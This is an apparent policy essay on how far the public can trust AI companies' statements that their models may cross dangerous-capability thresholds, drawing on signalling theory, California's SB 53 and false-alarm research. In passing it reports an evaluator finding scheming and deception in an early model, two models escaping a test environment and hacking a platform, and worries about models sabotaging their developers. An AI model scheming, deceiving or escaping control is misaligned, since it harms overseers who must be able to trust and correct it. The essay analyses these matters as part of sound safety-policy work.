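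The two states can't easily solve this by telling each other how strong they are, because they have reasons to mislead. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it to keep an attack a surprise. Fearon showed that in a simple version of this bargaining, an announcement generally has no effect if it has no downside for the state making it, because the state would make whichever announcement got it the best deal.

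His example of hidden strength is Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately, partly because Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. If Japan could have convinced Russia that its chances were this good, the two might have reached a deal. But Russia had no reason to believe a simple announcement, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

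AI companies face a similar problem. They might exaggerate a model's abilities to impress investors or governments, or play them down to avoid attracting thieves and regulators. Like Japan, they cannot publish their most convincing evidence, in their case because it would help people make a weapon.

Anthropic and OpenAI differed from bargaining states in several ways. They were not demanding anything from a rival or threatening to attack one. Competitors could test their models directly because the models were on sale, whereas Russia could not test the Japanese army. Japan knew more about its own strength than Russia did, but the companies said they were unsure what their models could do. Their announcements also came with safeguards that cost money.

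The most important difference is that Russia needed to know how well Japan could fight, while the 2025 thresholds were about whether amateurs could use a model to make weapons, which is a poor guide to the strength of a company or its government. Fearon's argument fits better in the scenario in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post about states competing to build superintelligent AI. It argues that hidden capabilities, and especially the difficulty of making promises that both sides can trust, could lead one state to attack before another builds such a system. A state worried about that would want to know how quickly its rival's AI research was advancing, which it could not have learned from a label about biological weapons.

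## Why believe a company's statement about its own model?

Only the companies and the testers they chose could work with versions of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent that had no safeguards. Everyone else had to decide how much to trust the companies' statements. That decision depends partly on what a company gains or loses by admitting its model may be dangerous.

### Reasons to declare and reasons to keep quiet

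A company that warns about its own model looks careful, but it also advertises how powerful the model is, so some people suspected marketing. The company may also gain influence over regulation. OpenAI lobbied against California's AI safety law, SB 53, in 2025. But in August 2026 it asked the state to make the law stricter by requiring monitoring of new models for serious incidents during training and testing, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A month earlier, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

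Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because newcomers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring. OpenAI had made much the same argument in 2025 while asking for fewer state rules. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary.

A declaration may protect the company if someone later uses the model in an attack, because the company can point out that it gave a warning and added safeguards. But a victim's lawyer could use the same warning to argue that the company knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

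The reasons to keep quiet are mostly about money and time. Classifiers use computing power and block some legitimate users, and a release may have to wait for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Opus 4 came out, set harsher consequences. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, and no stopgap was good enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. The company expected this to happen rarely, but a declaration could still be ruinous for an unprepared developer. Anthropic, however, had spent months preparing.

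### The pressure to say no

The most direct evidence about these incentives comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views, Karnofsky (2026) described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities".

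The pressure concerned two thresholds above the one that Anthropic could not rule out for Opus 4: CBRN-4, which covers substantial help to state weapons programmes, and a dramatic acceleration of AI research. People at Anthropic generally understood the old policy to mean that a model past either threshold would need protection from government-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching one of these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences that quickly without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company", with little visible benefit to the public.

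Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. But GovAI's analysis of the rewrite, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, points out that a company with this incentive could give a misleading picture of the risk. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause unilaterally, and Karnofsky expects honest reporting to be easier without it.

Karnofsky wanted the change, so this account is also an argument for it. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader objected that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts in the post that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Another reader was astonished that people could discuss the decision at such length without mentioning the financial interests of those involved. Even so, few employees would invent a story about pressure inside their own company to deny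 danger, and the story fits what an outsider would have guessed.

If Karnofsky is right, an admission of possible danger deserves more trust than a denial. In May 2025 Anthropic admitted it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. It also denied that Sonnet 4 needed ASL-3 and that Opus 4 needed ASL-4. Both denials spared it expense, the second far more because Anthropic had no ASL-4 protections to turn on. Both may still be true, but they needed stronger evidence than the admission did, and it isn't clear that they had it.

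OpenAI's announcements about Astra are good evidence that a developer will sometimes make a declaration that hurts its own interests. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion only the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development. On 1 September OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the threshold. But the attack on Hugging Face had already become public, so a denial would have been hard to believe.

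### What the safeguards cost

Economists have explained why an expensive message can be more convincing than a free one. In 1973 Michael Spence described a job market in which employers cannot tell which applicants are productive. Suppose productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and the others 1. A year of education costs productive workers 0.5, because they find studying easier, and costs the others 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else.

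A productive worker then spends 0.75 on education to earn an extra 1. The others would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so they don't. Employers can now tell the two groups apart, even if the education taught nobody anything. This only works because the education costs each group a different amount. If everyone could get it for 0.75, everyone would, and employers would learn nothing from it.

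*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied this idea to AI. It described four ways to make a message costly. A sender can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break ("tying hands"), spend money that it cannot get back, take on ongoing costs, or spend money up front that it can later recover. Anthropic's declaration involved at least the first three, since the company had published a policy, built classifiers and then had to keep running them.

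The classifiers needed fairly little extra computing power. A few months before Opus 4 came out, Anthropic's researchers published a paper reporting that an early version added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, or about one in 260. The classifiers on Opus 4 were smaller, so they probably needed less. In January 2026 Anthropic described a newer design that added roughly 1% and refused about one ordinary request in 2,000.

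Staff time may have been the larger expense. The work Karnofsky lists includes fitting the classifiers into Anthropic's products, handling complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, deciding who should get exemptions, and making sure other companies selling access to Claude ran the same checks. Much of this needed help from busy people with other priorities. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic's models would have become as hard to jailbreak without the company's policy, but is "pretty uncertain" whether the result was worth the effort.

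It is harder to judge how much of a burden the security controls were. In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of planned measures that included sweeping its premises for surveillance devices and planting fake model weights to catch intruders. It already had many of these measures in place, and a company with valuable trade secrets would want most of them anyway, so they are weak evidence about biological weapons. Limits on outgoing data are a better example of a burden that came from the policy. Karnofsky thinks they were a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected more ordinary security work as a result.

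OpenAI has been vaguer about its costs. In August 2026 it said that stronger security for training and testing its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But Quiroz-Gutierrez reported no figures, and OpenAI was then asking California to impose similar requirements on its competitors.

These costs show that the companies thought the safeguards were worth having, but they don't show that either model had crossed a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards cost a company $10 million and would save it $1 billion if its model turned out to be dangerous. They are worth buying if the company thinks the chance of danger is more than 1%. If the price falls to $1 million, any chance above 0.1% is enough. Cheaper classifiers are good for safety, but they make a company's use of them weaker evidence that it thinks its model is dangerous.

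In Spence's model, a signal separates two groups only if its cost differs between them. A classifier costs the same to run on a harmless model as on a dangerous one. Paying for one can therefore help show that a company is careful, but it is much weaker evidence that the company's model is dangerous. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite also weakens the signal. Without the threat of a pause, the company has less reason to hide bad news, so announcing it is less impressive to outsiders.

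### Which insiders ASL-3 has to stop

A public promise constrains a company only if the company cannot easily change it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic widened a narrow exception for insiders in its ASL-3 security standard. The exception now covers all insiders working for a government, as well as anyone who has access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access.

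Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security standard at the last minute. Nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exception covered, and Greenblatt guessed that it could be a large share. Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic might have been breaking its own policy before the change. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out the danger, and Greenblatt saw little reason to change the standard if Anthropic already met it. Greenblatt also offered innocent explanations, such as that Anthropic had been relying on temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up.

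Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The biological threat involves large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not add much to the risk. ASL-3 security also applies to models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, but with those models Anthropic worried mainly that the AI itself might sabotage the company from within.

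Greenblatt replied that someone might steal a model for commercial reasons and that it could then spread widely. Greenblatt thought the argument about AI research was even weaker, because a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own work. I think "minor" understates the change, but Anthropic's reasoning is fairly convincing when applied to amateurs seeking biological weapons, who are more likely to find a jailbreak online than to recruit an Anthropic engineer.

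People were also confused about what ASL-3 security was meant to achieve. According to Karnofsky, some thought Anthropic was trying to stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which would have been unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which Anthropic probably met even without its limits on outgoing data.

Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, but it runs its models in other companies' data centres. A later post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that it probably could not withstand a team from a company that hosts its models' weights. An Anthropic employee replied that the May 2025 change had put this threat out of scope. The post's author estimated that this reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, when other readers had assumed 50 to 100. The employee doubted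 that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, but could not find out why Anthropic had worded the exception as it did. Another reply pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot reach customers' data.

If Anthropic's policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive decides what it means. An outsider who reads "ASL-3 security" therefore learns that Anthropic believes it has met its own interpretation of a standard it had just relaxed.

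### The promise to define ASL-4

The other dispute was about a promise from 2023. In its first policy, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and committed "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". When Opus 4 came out under ASL-3 protections, the company had not described the ASL-4 protections and had written in its policy only that it planned to add more information later. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

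A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. After Lovely published the article, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is getting close to a threshold, and that the current policy did not include them.

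Anthropic had dropped that part on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before the launch. According to the changelog in its policy, the company decided "not to maintain" the commitment because thresholds do not fall neatly into levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on Anthropic's website mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced.

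Anthropic did not break the policy in force in May 2025, but it had removed a promise shortly before the promise would have applied. Lovely asked what a commitment was worth if the company could do that without public scrutiny. The spokesperson objected that Anthropic could not change the policy at will, because the board must approve changes and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely was not reassured. The Trust was due to have appointed three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but the company's website listed only four directors. Anthropic had not answered a question about this when the article came out.

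The missing tests matter because Anthropic announced that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. If the company had published warning signs in advance, readers could have compared them with the results. Instead they had to accept its judgement on the tests, and for at least one test it did not know what score should count as a pass.

### What outside testers can check

Both companies let outsiders, including SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute, test their models before release. A company that misreported these testers' findings would risk public contradiction, which makes outright fabrication much harder. But the companies chose most of the testers, and readers learned most of the results from the companies' system cards. The US National Nuclear Security Administration's findings on Opus 4 never became public. Testers who want access to the next model also have a reason to stay on good terms with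 its developer.

Companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. A commenter on Lovely's article pointed out that Apollo, an outside evaluator, had found so much scheming and deception in an early version of Opus 4 that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic disclosed this, though the commenter thought it strange that the company had not brought Apollo back to test the final version. In October 2024, Anthropic also admitted to several lapses in following its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Anthropic itself judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

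The policy also called for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures. A reviewer could confirm that the chief executive had received a Capability Report without checking whether its conclusions were right. In April 2026 Anthropic went somewhat further, giving the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes how the company selects reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews contain.

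Ratings such as those by Stelling and colleagues compare the promises in companies' frameworks, so they don't show whether a company's statement about its model is right. A company with an excellent framework can still misjudge a model.

### The penalty for a false statement

In 2025, a company that misled the public about its model's dangers mainly risked its reputation. California added a legal penalty in January 2026, when the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect. The law prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks.

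The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do this is by giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a biological weapon. Information that people could easily find elsewhere does not count.

The penalty is limited in ways that favor companies. The ban does not cover statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and only large developers face the fine. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic would have made in under five hours at the $2 billion a year that Claude was earning in 2025. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while amending the bill, according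 to the California State Assembly analysis.

A precautionary declaration would be very hard to challenge under this law. To show that "we cannot rule it out" was false, the Attorney General would have to prove that the company could have ruled it out. A flat statement that a model is below the threshold is easier to disprove, so the law gives companies a small extra reason to hedge.

SB 53 may also encourage companies to say less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that companies could protect themselves by not talking about catastrophic risk at all. The worry is fair for interviews and social media posts, where Kaplan and Barak had used blunter language than their companies' system cards did. It applies less to the cards, because large developers must now publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They can black out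 sensitive details, but they have to explain why and keep the full version for five years.

### The first complaint about a High model

Within weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the model the company's first to reach High in cybersecurity.

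OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for such a model, to stop it from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not shown that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this ability. It had relied instead on substitute tests and its experts' judgement.

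Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release either way, and doubted that the company could show that the model lacked the ability. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

Everyone involved in the complaint accepted OpenAI's High label and argued about what the company owed the public after applying it. The complaint therefore did not test whether OpenAI had told the truth about what its model could do. If OpenAI had rated the model just below High, it would not have faced this complaint, so a law against misleading statements can also give a company a reason not to declare that its model has reached a threshold.

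## Does declaring a threshold as a precaution make the statement less informative?

A company that declares a threshold reached whenever it is in doubt will raise more false alarms than one that waits for strong evidence, but it will miss fewer dangerous models. Its declarations are therefore weaker evidence of danger, and the absence of one is stronger evidence of safety. Whether readers learn more or less overall depends on what they believed beforehand.

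### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that each model gets one score summing up all the test evidence. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for models below the risk threshold and on 2 for models above it. Either kind of model is equally likely to score 1. One model in five has crossed the threshold. Readers know all this, but they see only whether the company makes a declaration, not the score.

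Under a strict rule, the company declares when the score is above 2. Out of 1,000 models, 200 have crossed the threshold, and 100 of those score above 2. About 18 of the 800 that have not crossed also score above 2. A reader who hears a declaration should therefore think it 85% likely that the model has crossed (100 out of 118). Without a declaration, the likelihood is 11% (100 out of 882).

Under a precautionary rule, the company declares that a model has reached the threshold whenever its score is above 0. It now does so for about 195 of the 200 models that have crossed the threshold, but also for 400 of the 800 that have not.

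| | Strict rule | Precautionary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a declaration if the model has crossed | 50% | 98% |
| Chance of a declaration if it has not | 2% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio of a declaration | 22 | 2 |
| Reader's estimate after a declaration | 85% | 33% |
| Reader's estimate after silence | 11% | 1% |
| Average information | 0.20 bits | 0.14 bits |

The last row combines the effects on declarations and on silence. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. A reader who thinks a model has probability *p* of having crossed the threshold has −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits of uncertainty, which is 1 bit at 50%, 0.72 bits at 20% and zero when the reader is sure. Under the strict rule, 0.62 bits remain after a declaration and 0.51 after silence. Weighted by how often each happens, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.52 bits, so the message removes 0.20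 of the original 0.72. Under the precautionary rule it removes 0.14 bits, a little over a quarter less.

A precautionary declaration raises this reader's probability from 20% to 33%, which leaves the reader less sure than before because 33% is closer to an even chance. Almost all the value of the precautionary rule comes from the models that the company does not label.

Suppose instead that four models in five have crossed the threshold. Under the strict rule, the reader's estimate rises from 80% to 99% after a declaration and falls to 67% without one. Under the precautionary rule, it rises only to 89% after a declaration but falls to 15% without one. The precautionary rule is now more informative on average, at 0.20 bits compared with 0.14 for the strict rule. If half the models have crossed, the two rules tie. When people already expect a model to be dangerous, the useful news is that it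 isn't, and they can believe that news only if the company is cautious with its labels.

So declaring a threshold as a precaution does not always make the statement less informative. Readers who had followed the companies' warnings probably expected a declaration in 2025, so they would have learned more from the release of a similarly capable model without one. Readers who had never heard of the issue were closer to the 20% case.

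### When readers do not know the rule

The figures above apply only if readers know which rule the company used, and readers who see only a label may not know. A reader who mistakes a precautionary declaration for a strict one will think there is an 85% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, when the evidence supports 33%.

Even a careful reader learns less when the company doesn't say which rule it follows. If the reader thinks the two rules are equally likely, a declaration raises their estimate from 20% to 41%, and silence lowers it to 8%. They gain 0.11 bits of information on average, less than they would under either rule if they knew which one applied. Much of the harm that people attribute to precaution comes from this kind of confusion, which the company can prevent by stating its rule.

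Using three labels can be more informative. If "crossed" means a score above 2, "ruled out" a score below 0, and "cannot rule out" anything in between, the average information rises to 0.27 bits, more than under either two-label rule. The middle label alone leaves the reader's estimate at 20%, because it is given to about 48% of both the models that have crossed the threshold and those that have not. The gain comes from the other two labels, which no longer have to cover the doubtful cases.

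The middle label is useless here only because its range is symmetrical. If it covered scores between 1 and 2, it would raise the reader's estimate to 39%. Google's alert threshold is more like this narrower label, since a model must reach a certain level of ability to trigger it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups developers whose models triggered early warnings with those who could not rule out a crossing, although only an early warning is a finding about the model.

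The full wording of the 2025 declarations by Anthropic and OpenAI used the middle label. That wording alone gave readers little reason to change an earlier estimate. The reasons to do so came from test results, such as the planning trial for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent's better performance at literature searches.

The example also makes clearance look more reliable than it was. Its 1% chance that a cleared model has crossed the threshold assumes that the company never clears a model with a middling score. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 despite its middling scores on the virology tasks. That may have been a sound judgement, but it means Anthropic did not apply the precautionary rule in every case.

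### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, it described what it had originally planned to do once a model reached an important threshold. It would protect its own model, then use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. It expected that some later safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company to put in place alone, so it hoped the danger would be obvious to everyone by then.

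Anthropic says this mostly failed, "although there was some of this effect". The thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than the company had expected. Models clearly approached them, but the tests could not establish whether the models had crossed them. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution each time, and found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

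Anthropic called this situation a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as the example. Its models now pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing them isn't enough to argue that the risk is high, either. The company supported a long laboratory trial with novices to get better evidence, and the results were also ambiguous.

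In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky calls the same gap a "grey zone" and expects companies to stay in it for a long time. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that models would cross early enough for companies to prevent serious risk, but late enough for a campaign for global action to realistically succeed. He thinks most people would have seen it as "crying wolf" if Anthropic had stopped development in the grey zone.

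Anthropic stood to benefit from this account, because it was using the ambiguity to justify a policy with fewer hard commitments. But there is little doubt that the ambiguity is real, since OpenAI and Google reported the same difficulty with their own models.

### How far was precaution to blame?

Anthropic's explanation mixes a lack of evidence, a cautious rule and a hostile political climate. Changing one of these at a time helps separate their effects.

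If Anthropic had applied a strict rule instead of a precautionary one to the same tests, it would have made no declaration about Opus 4 in May 2025. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so the precaution did not replace a stronger statement it could have made. Under the strict rule, other companies and governments would have heard that no Anthropic model had reached the threshold, which is an even worse basis for joint action than "we cannot rule it out".

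Precaution makes a declaration less informative only to the extent that the tests fail to separate dangerous models from the rest. Suppose the tests were better, so that the two bell curves were centred on 0 and 4 instead of 0 and 2 and barely overlapped. The company could then declare at any score above 2 and still miss only one dangerous model in 44, as it did under the earlier precautionary rule. But a declaration would now raise the reader's estimate that the model is dangerous from 20% to 91%, rather than to 33%.

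*The current state of RSPs*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that good tests are hard to design in advance, even for capabilities that everyone agrees are dangerous, and that companies therefore leave their thresholds vague. It proposes judging a responsible scaling policy (RSP) by imagining that another company adopts it and puts someone in charge who thinks worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense. According to the post, nobody knows how to write a policy that passes this test without being extremely conservative. If so, a company with immature tests can rely on its staff's judgement, which outsiders cannot check, or on a very cautious rule, which will treat many harmless models as having reached the threshold.

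The effect of politics is harder to separate out. Anthropic complained that governments had begun to prioritize competitiveness and growth, and that discussion of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction" at the federal level in the United States. It is quite possible that a well-supported declaration would also have failed. California, New York and the EU did adopt rules that make developers publish safety frameworks, but none of these rules depended on a model having crossed a threshold. Karnofsky found in policy discussions that officials cared enormously about whether a safety practice was feasible without slowing the industry down, and he concluded that governments will more readily require what companies already do. On that view, running the classifiers at a reasonable cost did more for regulation than any statement about biological risk could have.

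In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the thresholds produced no consensus about risk, especially in biology. He argues that this was partly because Anthropic changed some of its requirements when they became inconvenient, a cause the company leaves out. People who had seen this had less reason to take its next announcement seriously. Better tests would not have answered this criticism, because it is about trust in the company.

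Precaution does seem to have had one drawback. Declaring that a model has reached a threshold is a single event that people can notice and organise around, but a precautionary rule triggers the declaration while the evidence is still too weak to persuade anyone. If convincing evidence about the same threshold arrives later, there is no new threshold to announce. Anthropic's plan needed the safeguards and the public argument to be ready at the same time, which its own rule made unlikely.

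### Reasons to declare without proof

The main defence of precaution is that safeguards matter more than how informative the declaration is. In the example, the strict rule leaves 100 of the 200 dangerous models without stronger protection, while the precautionary rule leaves only about five without it. But the precautionary rule also applies stronger protection to 400 harmless models, compared with 18 under the strict rule.

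Weather forecasters have a standard way to decide whether a trade like this is worthwhile. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied it to Aesop's fable about the shepherd boy. In their version, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, a total cost of $60. A wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. Responding is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%. A boy who followed this rule could be wrong as often as nine times in ten and still serve the village well.

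The two rules in the worked example imply very different values for this ratio. A model that scores exactly 2 has a 65% chance of having crossed the threshold, so the strict rule makes sense only if the burden of safeguards is about two-thirds as large as the harm they would prevent. A model that scores exactly 0 has a 3% chance, so the precautionary rule makes sense if the burden is about a thirtieth as large as the harm. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, a thirtieth is more believable, and Anthropic has described the burden of ASL-3 as reasonable.

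But Roulston and Smith also model villagers who get tired of false alarms. In their simplest version, forecasts of every probability are equally common, and the share of people who respond equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn. If responding costs very little, the best probability at which to start warning is about 58%, rather than close to zero. Britain's Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

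This argument against precaution is weaker for AI safeguards than for storm warnings, because a company switches on its own classifiers whether or not anyone believes the announcement. Listeners' tolerance for false alarms matters only when the company wants others to act, for example by passing a law or protecting their own models. Even then, Roulston and Smith found that raising the warning level gains little (under 5% of the expected cost) when near-certain forecasts are rare and people are quite intolerant of false alarms. Near-certain findings about biological weapons have been rare so far.

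If developers wait for proof that a model has reached a threshold, the proof may come too late. The quickest conclusive evidence would be an attack, and Anthropic says that by the time a long laboratory study is finished, more powerful models are available.

A third defence is that the companies published their doubts, so nobody had to mistake a precaution for proof that a model had reached the threshold. This defence holds for people who read the system cards, who lost very little information. But many others relied on news stories, some of which omitted the doubts or put them near the end. A company that knows this will happen can reasonably be expected to put the qualification in the label itself.

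### What tornado research says about false alarms

If developers keep declaring thresholds as a precaution and nothing happens, people may stop listening. Designers of industrial alarms have long known about this risk. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" common in safety-related workplaces, where engineers set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation so that they miss as little as possible. Most of the alarms are then false, and operators may come to trust them less and react more slowly.

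Tornado warnings are one of the best-studied cases of false alarms outside the workplace. About three in four American tornado warnings end without a confirmed tornado. The rate varies by region, so researchers can compare places with more and fewer false alarms.

Some studies of tornado warnings link false alarms to harm. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, estimated that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more in parts of the United States where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service and less willingness to respond. A forecaster who warns less often to protect public trust may therefore lose trust by missing more tornadoes.

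Other studies are more reassuring, or puzzling. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning about what they had done. For each additional percentage point in a county's false-alarm rate, the odds that a resident had taken protective action were about 2% lower. But most people thought false alarms were rare where they lived, and their impressions did not predict whether they acted. It is hard to see how a false-alarm rate could deter people who hardly notice it, and Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about the result.

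Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they had taken protective action. On average, people guessed that 39% of warnings were false, when the real figure in their counties was close to 90%. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, people mostly expected to feel relieved and grateful, and 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to the next warning. (It is easy to say so in a survey.)

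In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) experimentally varied how many false alarms people got. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, and cutting the rate slightly made no significant difference. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 354 people took part and the overall effect of false alarms was moderate.

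Individual cases can be much more extreme. Nautilus reported that the evacuation alarm in the town of Carnation has gone off falsely so many times that people no longer leave. Each time, the mayor drives up to the evacuation site, but nobody else comes.

This research gives some support to the worry that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, but not enough to assume that a few precautionary declarations will have that effect. The declarations also differ from tornado warnings, because people know within an hour or so whether a tornado came. When a company makes a declaration about a model and no attack follows, the model may have been harmless, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. No one can count the false alarms, so the public cannot learn from experience how reliable the declarations are, and careful and careless companies alike are protected from being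 proved wrong.

What people think a warning means seems to matter as much as how often it is wrong. Many of the residents Trainor and colleagues interviewed distinguished between a warning that was justified although nothing happened and one that was simply a mistake. The paper *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* similarly argues that people stop complying mainly when they hear each alert as a yes-or-no prediction that then fails, and it recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk. It notes that people later judged the evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, justified although the expected eruption never came, whereas failures to warn at other volcanoes drew lasting criticism. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about their warnings because this helps keep people's trust.

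By this standard the word "High" is badly chosen, and "cannot rule out" is clumsier but would age better.

### Separating the finding from the safeguards

One remedy is for the company to announce what it found separately from what it is doing. It could then add safeguards when it sees only a 3% chance of danger, without appearing to claim that danger is likely.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy lists capability thresholds among its recommendations for the whole industry and sets out the company's own plans separately. Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The report is supposed to explain how the models' abilities, the likely threats and the safeguards fit together, and to estimate the overall risk. Karnofsky contrasts this report, which only has to describe the risk, whatever it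 is, with a document meant to show that the company has met a standard.

GovAI welcomed the reports but pointed out a drawback. A pause would have made everyone pay attention to a finding of unacceptable danger. When a company reports the same finding but defends releasing the model anyway, others can ignore the finding more easily because it no longer leads to a pause.

### Publishing a probability

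A company could also state how likely it thinks a model is to have crossed the threshold. In the worked example, a reader who learns the exact probability implied by the score gains 0.34 bits on average, compared with 0.27 from three labels and at most 0.20 from the two-label rules. A regulator that wants to act at 5% and an investor who worries only at 50% can both use the same probability.

This remedy also has the best experimental support. In the road-salting experiment, adding a probability to the forecasts improved both compliance and the quality of decisions, which slightly reducing the rate of false alarms had not done. Roulston and Smith recommend probabilities because they let people judge for themselves how much they stand to lose and how many false alarms they will put up with, which a forecaster issuing a plain warning has to guess.

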